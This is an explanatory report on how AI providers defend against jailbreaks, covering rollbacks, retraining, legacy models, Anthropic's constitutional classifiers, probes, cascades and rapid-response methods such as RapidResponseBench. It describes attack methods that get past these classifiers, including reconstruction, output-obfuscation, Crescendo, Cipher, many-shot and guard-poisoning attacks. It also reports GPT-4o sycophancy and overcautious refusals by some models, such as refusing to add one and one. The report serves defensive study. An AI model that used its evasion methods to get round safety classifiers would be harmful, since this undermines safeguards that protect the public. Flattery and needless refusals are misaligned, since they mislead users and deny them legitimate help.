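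A paywall reduces the number of people who can misuse a feature and makes them easier to trace, but subscribers can still make the same requests. Indonesia blocked Grok the day after xAI introduced the paywall, and Malaysia followed a day later. xAI could have switched the feature off entirely until it had a better safeguard, as it had done with Grok's replies in July.

Banning an account stops one attacker, who may open another account, and does not stop anyone else who has learned the technique. A provider can restrict a group of users only if it can tell who belongs to it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, including Americans.

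### Going back to an earlier version

If an update causes the problem, the provider can direct traffic back to the previous version, whose weights it has kept. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement with the user), not a jailbreak.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend, users complained that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began removing the cause by restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

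A provider can take much longer than this to recognise that an update has made things worse. In August 2025, a change to the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours before the company reversed it, according to a notice quoted by Willison. Anthropic then found that the change had also affected Opus 4.0 and reversed it there too. This fault was also unrelated to jailbreaks.

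Rolling back to an earlier model version stops a jailbreak only if that version resisted it. If an update accidentally weakens the model's refusals, restoring the old weights fixes that. But a rollback doesn't stop a technique that works on both versions, and it may bring back other jailbreaks that the update had stopped.

### Training a new version to resist

The remaining option is to change the weights so that the model itself refuses. The provider collects examples of the jailbreak, produces variants, and rewards the model during training for refusing them. It also has to reward the model for answering harmless requests with similar wording. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse the wording instead of the harmful request, much as the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to add one and one when the question came inside an old jailbreak. Even after testing, new versions can have unexpected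 faults. Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a blogger's review of Claude Opus 4.7, mentions strange, unwarranted refusals, some of which Anthropic had yet to fix.

Successive Claude models seem to have become more resistant to known jailbreaks. 0DIN tests its whole catalogue of jailbreaks on each new model at release. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

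Hall describes the last figure, 11, as a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. Fable 5 also came with a new set of classifiers, and the counts don't separate their effect from that of training, so the drop from 91 to 11 may owe more to the classifiers than to the weights. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

0DIN also benefits commercially when customers worry about old jailbreaks, because it runs a jailbreak bounty programme and sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks. Hall attributes the suspension of Fable 5 to a jailbreak that spread widely online, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

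Even if the counts are accurate, they measure resistance to known techniques. Developers can train against any jailbreak that becomes public, so a model can become much more resistant to old attacks without becoming equally resistant to new ones. Hall expects the count for Fable 5 to rise as more researchers try their own techniques on it.

### Older versions that stay on sale

Training a better version protects people from misuse of an older version only if the new one replaces it. Providers often keep older models available because business customers have built software around them. A customer may have spent months checking that a particular version fills in forms correctly or writes code in the right style. Changing that version without warning could break the customer's product, so providers give each version its own name and let customers decide when to switch.

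That also lets an attacker choose the version that is easiest to jailbreak. 0DIN's counts imply that at least 39 of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 failed on Opus 4.8. Anyone who could still select Opus 4.7 could keep using those jailbreaks, unless Anthropic had also blocked them there. Similarly, software that kept calling the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got none of the protection OpenAI had added by November.

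The danger depends on what the older model can do. Jailbreaking it is of little use to someone who needs the newest model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. But many harmful requests, such as those for fraudulent emails, don't require the newest model. For these, an attacker has no reason to spend days on a well-defended model when the same company offers one that is easier to jailbreak.

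The provider can help protect an old version against jailbreaks without changing its weights by putting its newest classifier, which is a separate model, in front of it. This takes money and engineering time, and it may block requests that customers have relied on for months, the kind of disruption they stayed on the old version to avoid. The provider can also retire the version after giving customers time to move.

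Retiring an old model version can take a long time. When Opus 4.7 came out, Zvi reminded readers who disliked it that Opus 4.6 was still available. Dubach (2026) notes that Anthropic was still selling Opus 4.6 as a legacy model after releasing Opus 5.5, and listed February 5, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.6, about a year after its launch.

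## How safety classifiers are built, retrained and redeployed

Anthropic's classifiers are the best documented of those that providers put in front of their models. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the January 2025 system. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, describes a redesign made after testers found weaknesses that retraining alone was unlikely to fix.

### From written rules to training examples

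Anthropic calls the written rules behind its classifier training examples a constitution, and the sample it has published is for chemical weapons. The harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and the safe storage of household products. It also lists some harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier learns to ignore them.

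A language model then writes requests and answers for every category. Anthropic uses a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse, since an ordinary version would refuse to write half of the examples. Another model removes any remaining refusals. Each example's label comes from the category it was written for, so nobody has to collect and label conversations by hand.

The provider then augments the examples, changing their form but not their meaning. Software translates them, paraphrases them, puts them inside known jailbreaks and combines these changes. The provider can add a new jailbreak at this stage, along with automatically generated variants. Harmless examples need the same treatment, or the classifier could block any question that uses a jailbreak's wording, as GPT-3.5 did. Anthropic makes one deliberate exception and trains its input classifier to block attempts to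 set up a coded language with the model, whatever the subject.

The harmless examples also help to stop attacks. When Anthropic left out the ones generated from its harmless rules, the classifiers became much worse at catching jailbreaks. Without them, a classifier gives high scores to innocent chemistry questions, so the provider has to raise the threshold to allow those questions, which also lets more attacks through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly published classifier trained in a similar way on about 1.26 million examples, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden category, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

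More training data can also make a classifier worse. Anthropic used a model to invent new attacks for training its first classifiers, but left this data out of a later version because many of the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories.

### Training and setting the threshold

Anthropic trains the classifier by fine-tuning a small language model on these examples. It gets better results from a model that has not been trained for chat. A chat model may already classify all discussion of explosives as harmful, even when the classifier's rules cover only chemical weapons.

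The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier because it must predict from an unfinished answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. To test whether the output classifier stops answers soon enough, Anthropic cut off jailbroken answers where their score first passed the threshold. In 1.17% of the attempts, the text before the cut already contained harmful information.

To set the threshold, the provider runs the classifier on conversations that it assumes are harmless. Suppose it has 10,000 of them and will accept blocking 0.1%. It sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the tenth highest, so ten conversations score above it. Then it measures how many known jailbreaks score above it. Two classifiers need two thresholds, so Anthropic tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within its limits on false positives. In 2025 it allowed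 the system to block up to 5% of single questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For longer WildChat conversations, it allowed an increase of at most half a percentage point over the unguarded model. It set another limit of 5 percentage points for OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that look harmful.

Public conversations only approximate a provider's own traffic. Anthropic later set two systems to block 0.1% of WildChat, but on its live traffic one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Providers can measure the live rate before release with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything and the provider counts what it would have blocked. If that rate is acceptable, the provider can turn on blocking.

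### The 2025 system

Anthropic's first large test used a prototype tuned for security over usability, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took part, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. This suggested that classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks, but the prototype refused too many requests for most customers to accept.

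One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was that the server sent up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining a classifier can't fix a fault in the software around it, so a provider has to test the complete service after every update.

To make the system practical to use, Anthropic built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons, expanded the rules for what counts as harmless and recalibrated the thresholds. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the resulting system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and, on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

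However, automated attacks don't adapt to a defence the way people do, and four people beat the classifiers on every question in the public challenge described earlier.

### Which step changes when the threat changes

The provider's first change depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | First thing to change |
|---|---|
| The rules don't cover a dangerous subject | The harmful rules |
| Attackers have a new disguise for a subject that the rules cover | The augmentations |
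| The classifier blocks too many questions about a harmless subject | The harmless rules |
| A jailbreak scores just below the threshold | The threshold, until a retrained classifier is ready |
| The harm is apparent only from the prompt and the answer together | The design of the classifier |

After changing the rules or augmentations, the provider generates new examples and trains a new classifier. It then chooses a new threshold, because the new classifier may give the same conversation a different score. Anthropic also recommends testing for regressions. A new classifier can catch more jailbreaks overall and still miss one type that the old version stopped.

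Retraining a classifier is much less work than retraining the main model. In an early version of this work, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on about 70,000 prompts in a single pass. A classifier also outputs only a score, so the provider mainly has to check which attacks it catches and which harmless requests it blocks.

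Cunningham and colleagues considered building the detection into the main model's training. They warned that this could have side effects on the model's performance, make patching less flexible and further complicate an already complex training process. The approach may also work poorly. When Anthropic tried training harmful behaviour out of a model with examples of successful attacks, the improvement didn't reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code.

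### The redesign of January 2026

Anthropic kept attacking its own system and found two kinds of jailbreak that got past it. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request across harmless-looking material and gets the model to reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has the prompt can understand it.

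Both types of attack tend to make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Anthropic wasn't reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggested that someone could find a third that reduced the model's capability less.

Even after retraining, an output classifier that receives only the answer can't catch every coded response. If the prompt sets up a code in which the names of foods stand for chemicals, the answer could match an ordinary food recipe word for word. No training data or threshold can separate two identical texts, so the classifier needs the prompt as well.

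Anthropic therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the model often reassembles the scattered pieces in its answer. Anthropic built the exchange classifier without a new training method, by giving its ordinary input classifier the whole exchange.

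Paid attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older design because a larger model was now checking the answers.

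### Checking cheaply first

To reduce computation, Anthropic split the work between two classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the small classifier uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the provider can set that classifier's threshold low.

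The cost of a cascade is:

total cost = cost of first stage + (share of traffic passed on × cost of second stage)

Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two-stage cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. With newer classifier models and other engineering improvements as well, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

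In a cascade, attackers need to fool only the small classifier, because a jailbreak it misses never reaches the large one. Cunningham and colleagues had warned that even a slightly weaker first stage could help an attacker considerably. Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks it had collected, but the classifier may still miss new ones.

The cascade did about as well as the exchange classifier in the bounty tests, with 5 high-risk vulnerabilities found in 569,000 queries. No single jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

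### Linear probes

The final design replaces the small classifier with something cheaper still. As a model processes text, it calculates a large set of intermediate numbers for each token, called activations. The server has to calculate these anyway to produce the answer. A linear probe uses them to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = sigmoid(W · activations + b)

W contains one weight for each activation, and training sets these weights along with the constant b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the results and b to get a score, z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), converts this score to a probability. If a model had only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and b = −1, the score would be (2 × 1.5) + (1 × −1) − 1 = 1 and the probability about 73%.

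Running a probe takes very little computation. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations.

A single alarming word can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation. During training, Anthropic therefore averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

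average score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆) / 16

If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The token scoring 12 would give almost 100% on its own. In live use, Anthropic replaces the simple average with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because the server then stores one number instead of sixteen.

Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token, and a harmful exchange can open with the same sentences as a harmless one. Anthropic addresses this by giving the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. Training then barely penalizes a low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, but heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm in a harmless one. This matches deployment, where a single flag is enough to stop an answer.

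The probe did almost as well as the larger of the cascade's two classifiers on about 7,000 saved attacks, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The two tend to make different mistakes, so Anthropic uses both. The probe checks every exchange, and when it sends one to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If a jailbreak gets −1 from the classifier, which suggests it is harmless, but 3 from the probe, the combined score is 1.2, or a probability of 77%.

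A probe is harder to reuse than a separate classifier because its weights are fitted to one model's activations. A provider can put the same classifier in front of several models, but must train a new probe for each new main model. The existing probe may still work after a smaller update. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on a model still detected harmful requests after the model was further trained to communicate in ciphers.

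### How much the redesign improved

Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computation (older design = 100) | Live traffic refused |
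|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computation. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system on the model it protected. The lower overhead gives providers much less reason to leave a model unguarded.

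Anthropic's final system refused about a third less traffic than the older design, at 0.05% compared with 0.073%. The 0.073% comes from rebuilding the older design and measuring it on live traffic. This is a closer comparison than the 87% drop Anthropic advertises, which starts from a 0.38% rate measured on a small sample with classifiers that had different rules. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one.

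The security figures are based on few cases. Attackers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could be partly luck. The three later systems together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence of a real improvement, although Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds.

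The final system withstood the 1,700 hours of attacks mentioned earlier, except for one high-risk vulnerability that took 30 hours to find. But bounty testers also failed to find a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade give near-complete answers to all eight questions, and outside experts then broke it. Surviving a bounty is therefore fairly weak evidence that a system will withstand the most skilled attackers.

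### What other providers disclose

Google DeepMind published a similar design in the same month. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say their findings informed the probes now running in Google's public Gemini products. The two companies arrived at their designs independently, according to the blog post *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

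Google's cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above an upper one. A language model judges only the prompts in between. In one test, the system used the language model for 8% of prompts and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. When choosing thresholds, Google gives the most weight to avoiding false positives on ordinary traffic, because harmful requests about cyberattacks closely resemble the everyday work of security staff and programmers.

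Google's probes were less reliable on long prompts. If a probe averages its scores over a whole document, thousands of harmless words can dilute the score of one harmful paragraph. Training on long documents would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead made the probe use the score of the highest-scoring part of the text rather than the average.

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, found a drawback to relying on the highest scores. A biologist's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a harmful one, and a few of those terms may be enough to set off the probe. Adding more categories to the harmless rules was not enough to fix this, since Anthropic had already included many harmless scientific examples in its training data and the false alarms continued. The researchers instead changed how the probe learns, averaging the eight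 highest-scoring windows of text so that one suspicious phrase had less effect. With false positives held at 1%, this improved the detection rate by about 36% over earlier probes, though the gain was much smaller on shorter, more general conversations.

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 describe a different first stage, a fast classifier that determines whether content is about biology. If it is, the content goes to a second check that uses more compute. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising an attack, and the first stage needs no update when attackers invent a new way to ask an openly biological question. But it also sends harmless biology questions, such as homework, to the second stage, and it can still miss an attack that disguises the subject.

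Neither company claims to have solved the problem of attackers who keep adjusting their attacks to get past a defence. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. They cite other researchers who argue that preventing them is extremely difficult and may be impossible.

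## Blocking a class of jailbreaks from a few examples

Attackers who keep adjusting their technique can usually get past a classifier eventually, so a provider has to learn from the jailbreaks that succeed. A new jailbreak often reaches the provider as a single example, such as a bounty report or one conversation in the logs. Teaching a classifier to block that exact text does little good, because the next attacker will ask about something else in different words. In November 2024, Peng and colleagues tested whether a provider could block a whole technique after seeing it once. They had a language model write hundreds of imitations of the example, a step they call jailbreak proliferation, and adapted the defence to all of them.

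Peng worked at Anthropic, which soon adopted the method. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4, cites the research as an important reason to believe the company can fix jailbreaks promptly, as its safety standard requires.

### Recognising harm too late

The experiment assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer, but only in offline review, after sending it to the user. The provider then has to stop the next jailbreak by looking only at the prompt.

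Peng and colleagues therefore put the defence on the input side, where it adds little delay. For the offline review, they used a Llama model with 70 billion weights and treated its labels as ground truth for which answers were harmful.

Unlike the defence in this experiment, real providers can now stop an answer partway with output classifiers like Anthropic's. But the experimental defence gets a correctly labelled example of every new technique, whereas a real monitor can miss one, as UK AISI showed when it found jailbreaks that worked against OpenAI's monitoring.

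### One jailbreak, a thousand imitations

The procedure for the strongest version of the defence has six steps:

1. The provider collects one or a few successful jailbreaks that use each new strategy.
2. It shows a language model one of these jailbreaks, along with a different harmful aim. The model first summarises the strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies the same strategy to the new aim.
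3. It repeats this 1,000 times for each strategy, dividing the attempts evenly among many harmful aims.
4. It adds an equal number of harmless prompts from real users.
5. It trains the input classifier on the mixture.
6. It resets the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses the same share of harmless prompts as before.

Changing the aim in the second step lets the classifier learn the technique. If every training example were about identity theft, the classifier could score well by blocking that topic and ignoring the disguise. Varying the topic while keeping the disguise roughly the same makes the disguise the more useful clue.

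The harmless prompts stop the classifier from blocking everything, but they come from ordinary conversations. Unlike Anthropic's later training examples, they don't include harmless questions worded like a jailbreak.

Proliferation resembles automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another to find weaknesses, but it copies an attack that has already worked instead of looking for new ones. Copying is easier but still fails quite often. In one failure that Peng and colleagues print, the model was supposed to imitate a request for a homemade bomb but wrote a question about building a warning signal for a community emergency plan. If nobody filters out such failures, the classifier learns to treat some harmless requests as attacks.

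The imitating model also has to comply with requests to write jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and took steps to keep it from refusing. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the procedure in *Rapid Poison* and found that GPT and Claude models refused the task, so they used Google's Gemini, whose safety filters are adjustable.

### Five ways to use the imitations

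Peng and colleagues compared five defences that all learn from the same observed jailbreaks, imitations and harmless prompts.

The simplest method uses regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. For example, one pattern might match any phone number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a pattern for each jailbreak and each imitation. Software then checks that the pattern matches the prompt it was written for and none of a set of harmless prompts. If the pattern fails, Claude gets the result and tries again, up to five times. The system blocks any prompt that matches an accepted pattern. Engineers can read the patterns and add new ones without retraining anything. Anthropic's safeguards report lists such filters among the extra layers the company might add if public exploits became too common.

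Guard fine-tuning is the six-step procedure above. The guard was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights that Meta had published. The researchers did not retrain all of those weights. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original grid of weights W unchanged and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

The training adjusts two thin grids, B and A. Their shared narrow dimension, r, was 8, and α, which controls the strength of the correction, was 32. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains about 16.8 million numbers, while its B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. For most target models, the training set had about 6,000 jailbreaks and 6,000 harmless prompts. The guard went through it once in batches of 32, for a total of about 375 small adjustments, which is very little training for a language model.

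The embedding method converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the linear probes in the previous section, learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. During training, each harmless prompt counts five times as much as each jailbreak, which discourages false positives.

In the few-shot method, the system finds the five jailbreaks in its collection that are most similar to the incoming prompt and includes them as examples when the guard classifies it. The guard's weights do not change, so a newly observed jailbreak can influence decisions as soon as the provider adds it to the collection.

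The fifth method adds a defensive suffix to the user's prompt and relies on the target model to refuse or answer. Claude writes a short reminder of the model's principles for each known jailbreak, and the researchers check whether the target now resists the jailbreak and still answers a harmless prompt. Claude can revise the reminder over up to five rounds. For a new prompt, the system looks up the suffix written for a similar jailbreak. This method is close to the system prompt edits described earlier, but with a different edit for each kind of attack. As with those edits, its weakness is that the model may not follow the added text.

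### RapidResponseBench

To compare the methods, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six published families of attack: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, Many-shot Jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. For each family they prepared three sets of jailbreaks. The first set contained examples the defence could learn from, the second contained new jailbreaks that used the same strategy, and the third contained jailbreaks that used an altered version of the strategy, which the defence had never seen. The altered version of Cipher, for instance, used a different code. Each set drew on 100 harmful requests from the existing AdvBench collection, and no request appeared in more than one set.

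The researchers ran the attacks against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs. To count false refusals, they used WildChat prompts, after filtering out inappropriate ones.

The researchers had to modify one jailbreak family, Many-shot Jailbreaking, to include it in the benchmark, because its original form never got past Llama Guard 2. The modified version exploits the guard's tendency to follow instructions. A guard that is itself a language model can be vulnerable to some of the same tricks as the model it protects, and Peng and colleagues call for further study of this.

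### Results after a single example

With one example from each family, guard fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new jailbreaks that used the same strategies. On the altered strategies, it cut the rate by 93.6%.

These percentages are reductions from the starting success rate, so the number of attacks that still succeed depends on how often they worked before. If 4,000 of every 10,000 attempts succeeded before, a 99.6% cut leaves 0.4% of 4,000, or 16 successes, for an attacker who copies the technique. A 93.6% cut leaves 6.4%, or 256 successes, for an attacker who varies it, which is 16 times as many.

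| Method | What an update changes | Same strategy | Altered strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A list of text patterns | More than a 15-fold cut from one example | Much weaker |
| Guard fine-tuning | The guard's weights | More than a 240-fold cut from one example | Best of the five, more than a 15-fold cut |
| Embedding classifier | A formula applied to numerical summaries | Some reduction | Much weaker |
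| Few-shot guard | The examples that the guard sees | Some reduction | Loses less than patterns or embeddings |
| Defensive suffix | Text added to the user's prompt | Some reduction | Sometimes better than on the same strategy |

The regular expressions did well on previously seen strategies because those attacks tend to reuse phrases and layouts. They no longer match once an attacker changes the phrases, so they are a reasonable stopgap for a jailbreak that thousands of people are copying from one post, but a poor defence against people who write new versions.

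Fine-tuning may have generalised best because it can adjust how Llama Guard 2 uses what it has already learned about language and harm. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their other results suggest it. A pattern has no earlier training to build on, and the embedding method can only draw a boundary through fixed summaries produced by another model. The few-shot guard starts with the same training as the fine-tuned one but is given only five examples at a time. Fine-tuning also improved the most as the number of imitations grew.

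With no imitations, the fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate was about 12% across the original and altered strategies together. With the full 1,000 attempts per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the available examples whenever they had fewer imitations, so every training set was the same size. The gain must therefore have come from the variety of the examples.

Without imitations, the defensive suffix beat both fine-tuning and regular expressions. More imitations barely improved it, but roughly halved the error rates of the regular expressions and the embedding classifier.

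The quality of the model writing the imitations mattered less than the number of imitations. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights, switching from the weakest to the strongest reduced the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones. A provider with limited computing power would probably do better to generate more imitations than to use a stronger model.

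### Newer guards and real attackers

The three target models and the guard are all more than two years old. Huang and colleagues came closest to repeating the experiment with newer models. They used Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 and 3, with PAIR, Cipher and Crescendo as the attacks. They trained the guard until it correctly classified at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks from each family, which shows that the procedure still works on a newer guard.

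However, they did not test Peng and colleagues' most striking claim. They started with 300 jailbreaks from each family and made an average of about three training examples from each, while Peng and colleagues made up to 1,000 from a single jailbreak. The test is also not fully independent, since Huang is affiliated with Anthropic as well as Princeton.

Anthropic's own test is more relevant to its models because the attacks came from people. The company split about 16,000 prompts from the testers who had attacked its first classifiers into an earlier half and a later half. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier attacks and tested it on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

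Dividing the data by date is a fairer test than dividing it at random, because a provider can only learn from past attacks. The reduction of about 95% is closer to the benchmark's result for altered strategies than to its result for familiar ones, which would make sense if the later attacks mixed old techniques with new ones. However, the same people wrote both halves, and they wrote the second half while attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to learn what the retrained classifier blocked and work around it.

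The benchmark has the same limitation. Researchers prepared its altered strategies in advance, so it tests what happens when an attacker changes a technique once, without seeing the result. A real attacker can see a refusal, change the prompt and try again. The 93.6% figure is therefore probably optimistic for persistent attackers, although it may be about right for people who take a slightly modified jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails.

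The averages can also hide a jailbreak that still works. In the example with 256 successes per 10,000 attempts, all six families might each succeed about 2.6% of the time, or five might always fail while the sixth succeeds about 15% of the time. The second case leaves attackers with a usable technique, so a provider needs to check each family separately before declaring the problem fixed.

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the system adapts might design attacks around it. Huang and colleagues have since shown that such attackers can corrupt the guard's training through the jailbreaks it learns from, so that it blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. An automatic check on incoming examples caught about 90% of the corrupted ones, but the researchers expect stronger attacks to get past current checks. A provider that retrains automatically on what attackers send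 therefore needs to inspect it first, even though this takes time.

### What counts as a harmful answer

AdvBench consists of short, blunt requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft. Their harmful aim is often recognisable under the disguise, which gives the guard an extra clue. That clue may be missing from the questions that worry Anthropic most, in which a person asks for help with a particular step in making a weapon and may use the vocabulary of ordinary science.

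The scoring is less demanding too. The judge model decides only whether a prompt produced a harmful response, while Anthropic's bounty tests also measure how detailed the answer is, so some of the benchmark's successes may be answers of little practical use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a paper about this problem, found significant shortcomings in earlier jailbreak benchmarks. It proposes questions that require specific harmful information, along with an automatic grader that measures how useful the answer is. Counting useless answers as successes inflates the success rate both before and after an update, so it is hard to tell whether they make the defence look better or worse.

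### Tuning and testing on the same harmless prompts

All five methods increased refusals of harmless WildChat prompts, and fine-tuning increased them the least. The fine-tuned guard trained on other WildChat prompts labelled as harmless, and the researchers set its threshold on that training set. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so some of its good performance may come from adapting to that dataset.

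There is evidence that the result holds more widely. Huang and colleagues also trained their guard on harmless WildChat prompts, but tested it on three other sets as well, including XSTest, a set of harmless instructions, and a set of real conversations with different chatbots. When nobody had tampered with the training, the guard blocked between 0.8% and 3.2% of the harmless prompts across the four sets. It blocked almost none of the questions in GPQA, a difficult science test.

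Anthropic's biology classifier did much worse on the same kind of material. After the update that cut attacks from 11% to 0.53%, it blocked 21.5% of GPQA's biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thinks the classifier had started to block general biology and expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would fix this.

The two results are compatible. Llama Guard 4 screens for many kinds of harm, and an ordinary science question resembles few of them. Anthropic's classifier screens for dangerous biology, so harmless biology questions are close to what it blocks. WildChat contains few such questions, so a provider could meet its limit on WildChat refusals while making the model noticeably worse for biologists.

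### Learning from attacks that nobody has tried

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) extends the idea with a defence that builds its own collection of knowledge about attacks and revises it using feedback. Across more than ten attack families and three target models, the defence detected 93.1% of attacks from the prompt alone. Checking the answer as well raised the rate only to 93.9%.

*DARWIN* (2026) combines proliferation, which steadily supplies training data, with a search for new attacks. One model keeps generating and combining attack strategies, and a guard trains continuously on the output. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine safety benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. Peng and colleagues suggested this combination in 2024 to improve performance on unfamiliar variants.

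Generating attacks in advance could let a provider block some of them before anyone uses them, whereas rapid response needs at least one successful attack to learn from. But a generator finds only the attacks its search reaches, and attackers may try others. A provider could sensibly use both methods. We can't use these figures to rank the newer systems against guard fine-tuning, because the researchers used different attacks, and a detection rate doesn't measure the same thing as a reduction in successful answers.

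### When a fast patch is fast enough

Peng and colleagues expect their method to work under certain conditions and do not claim that it prevents all misuse. The first condition is that the provider finds a jailbreak before someone does serious harm with it. This is most likely if the majority of people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to those of malicious attackers, because a bounty hunter's report then also protects against the attackers' jailbreaks. The benchmark does not measure how often this is the case.

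Writing the imitations and training the guard are only part of responding in time. The provider also needs someone with the authority to release the update, and software that can test and deploy it without a long queue. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks, depending on the severity of the jailbreak, even though it can build a new one in under an hour. Most of the delay therefore comes from steps other than the one Peng and colleagues made faster. Keeping this up for months, with each update building on the last, is a separate problem.

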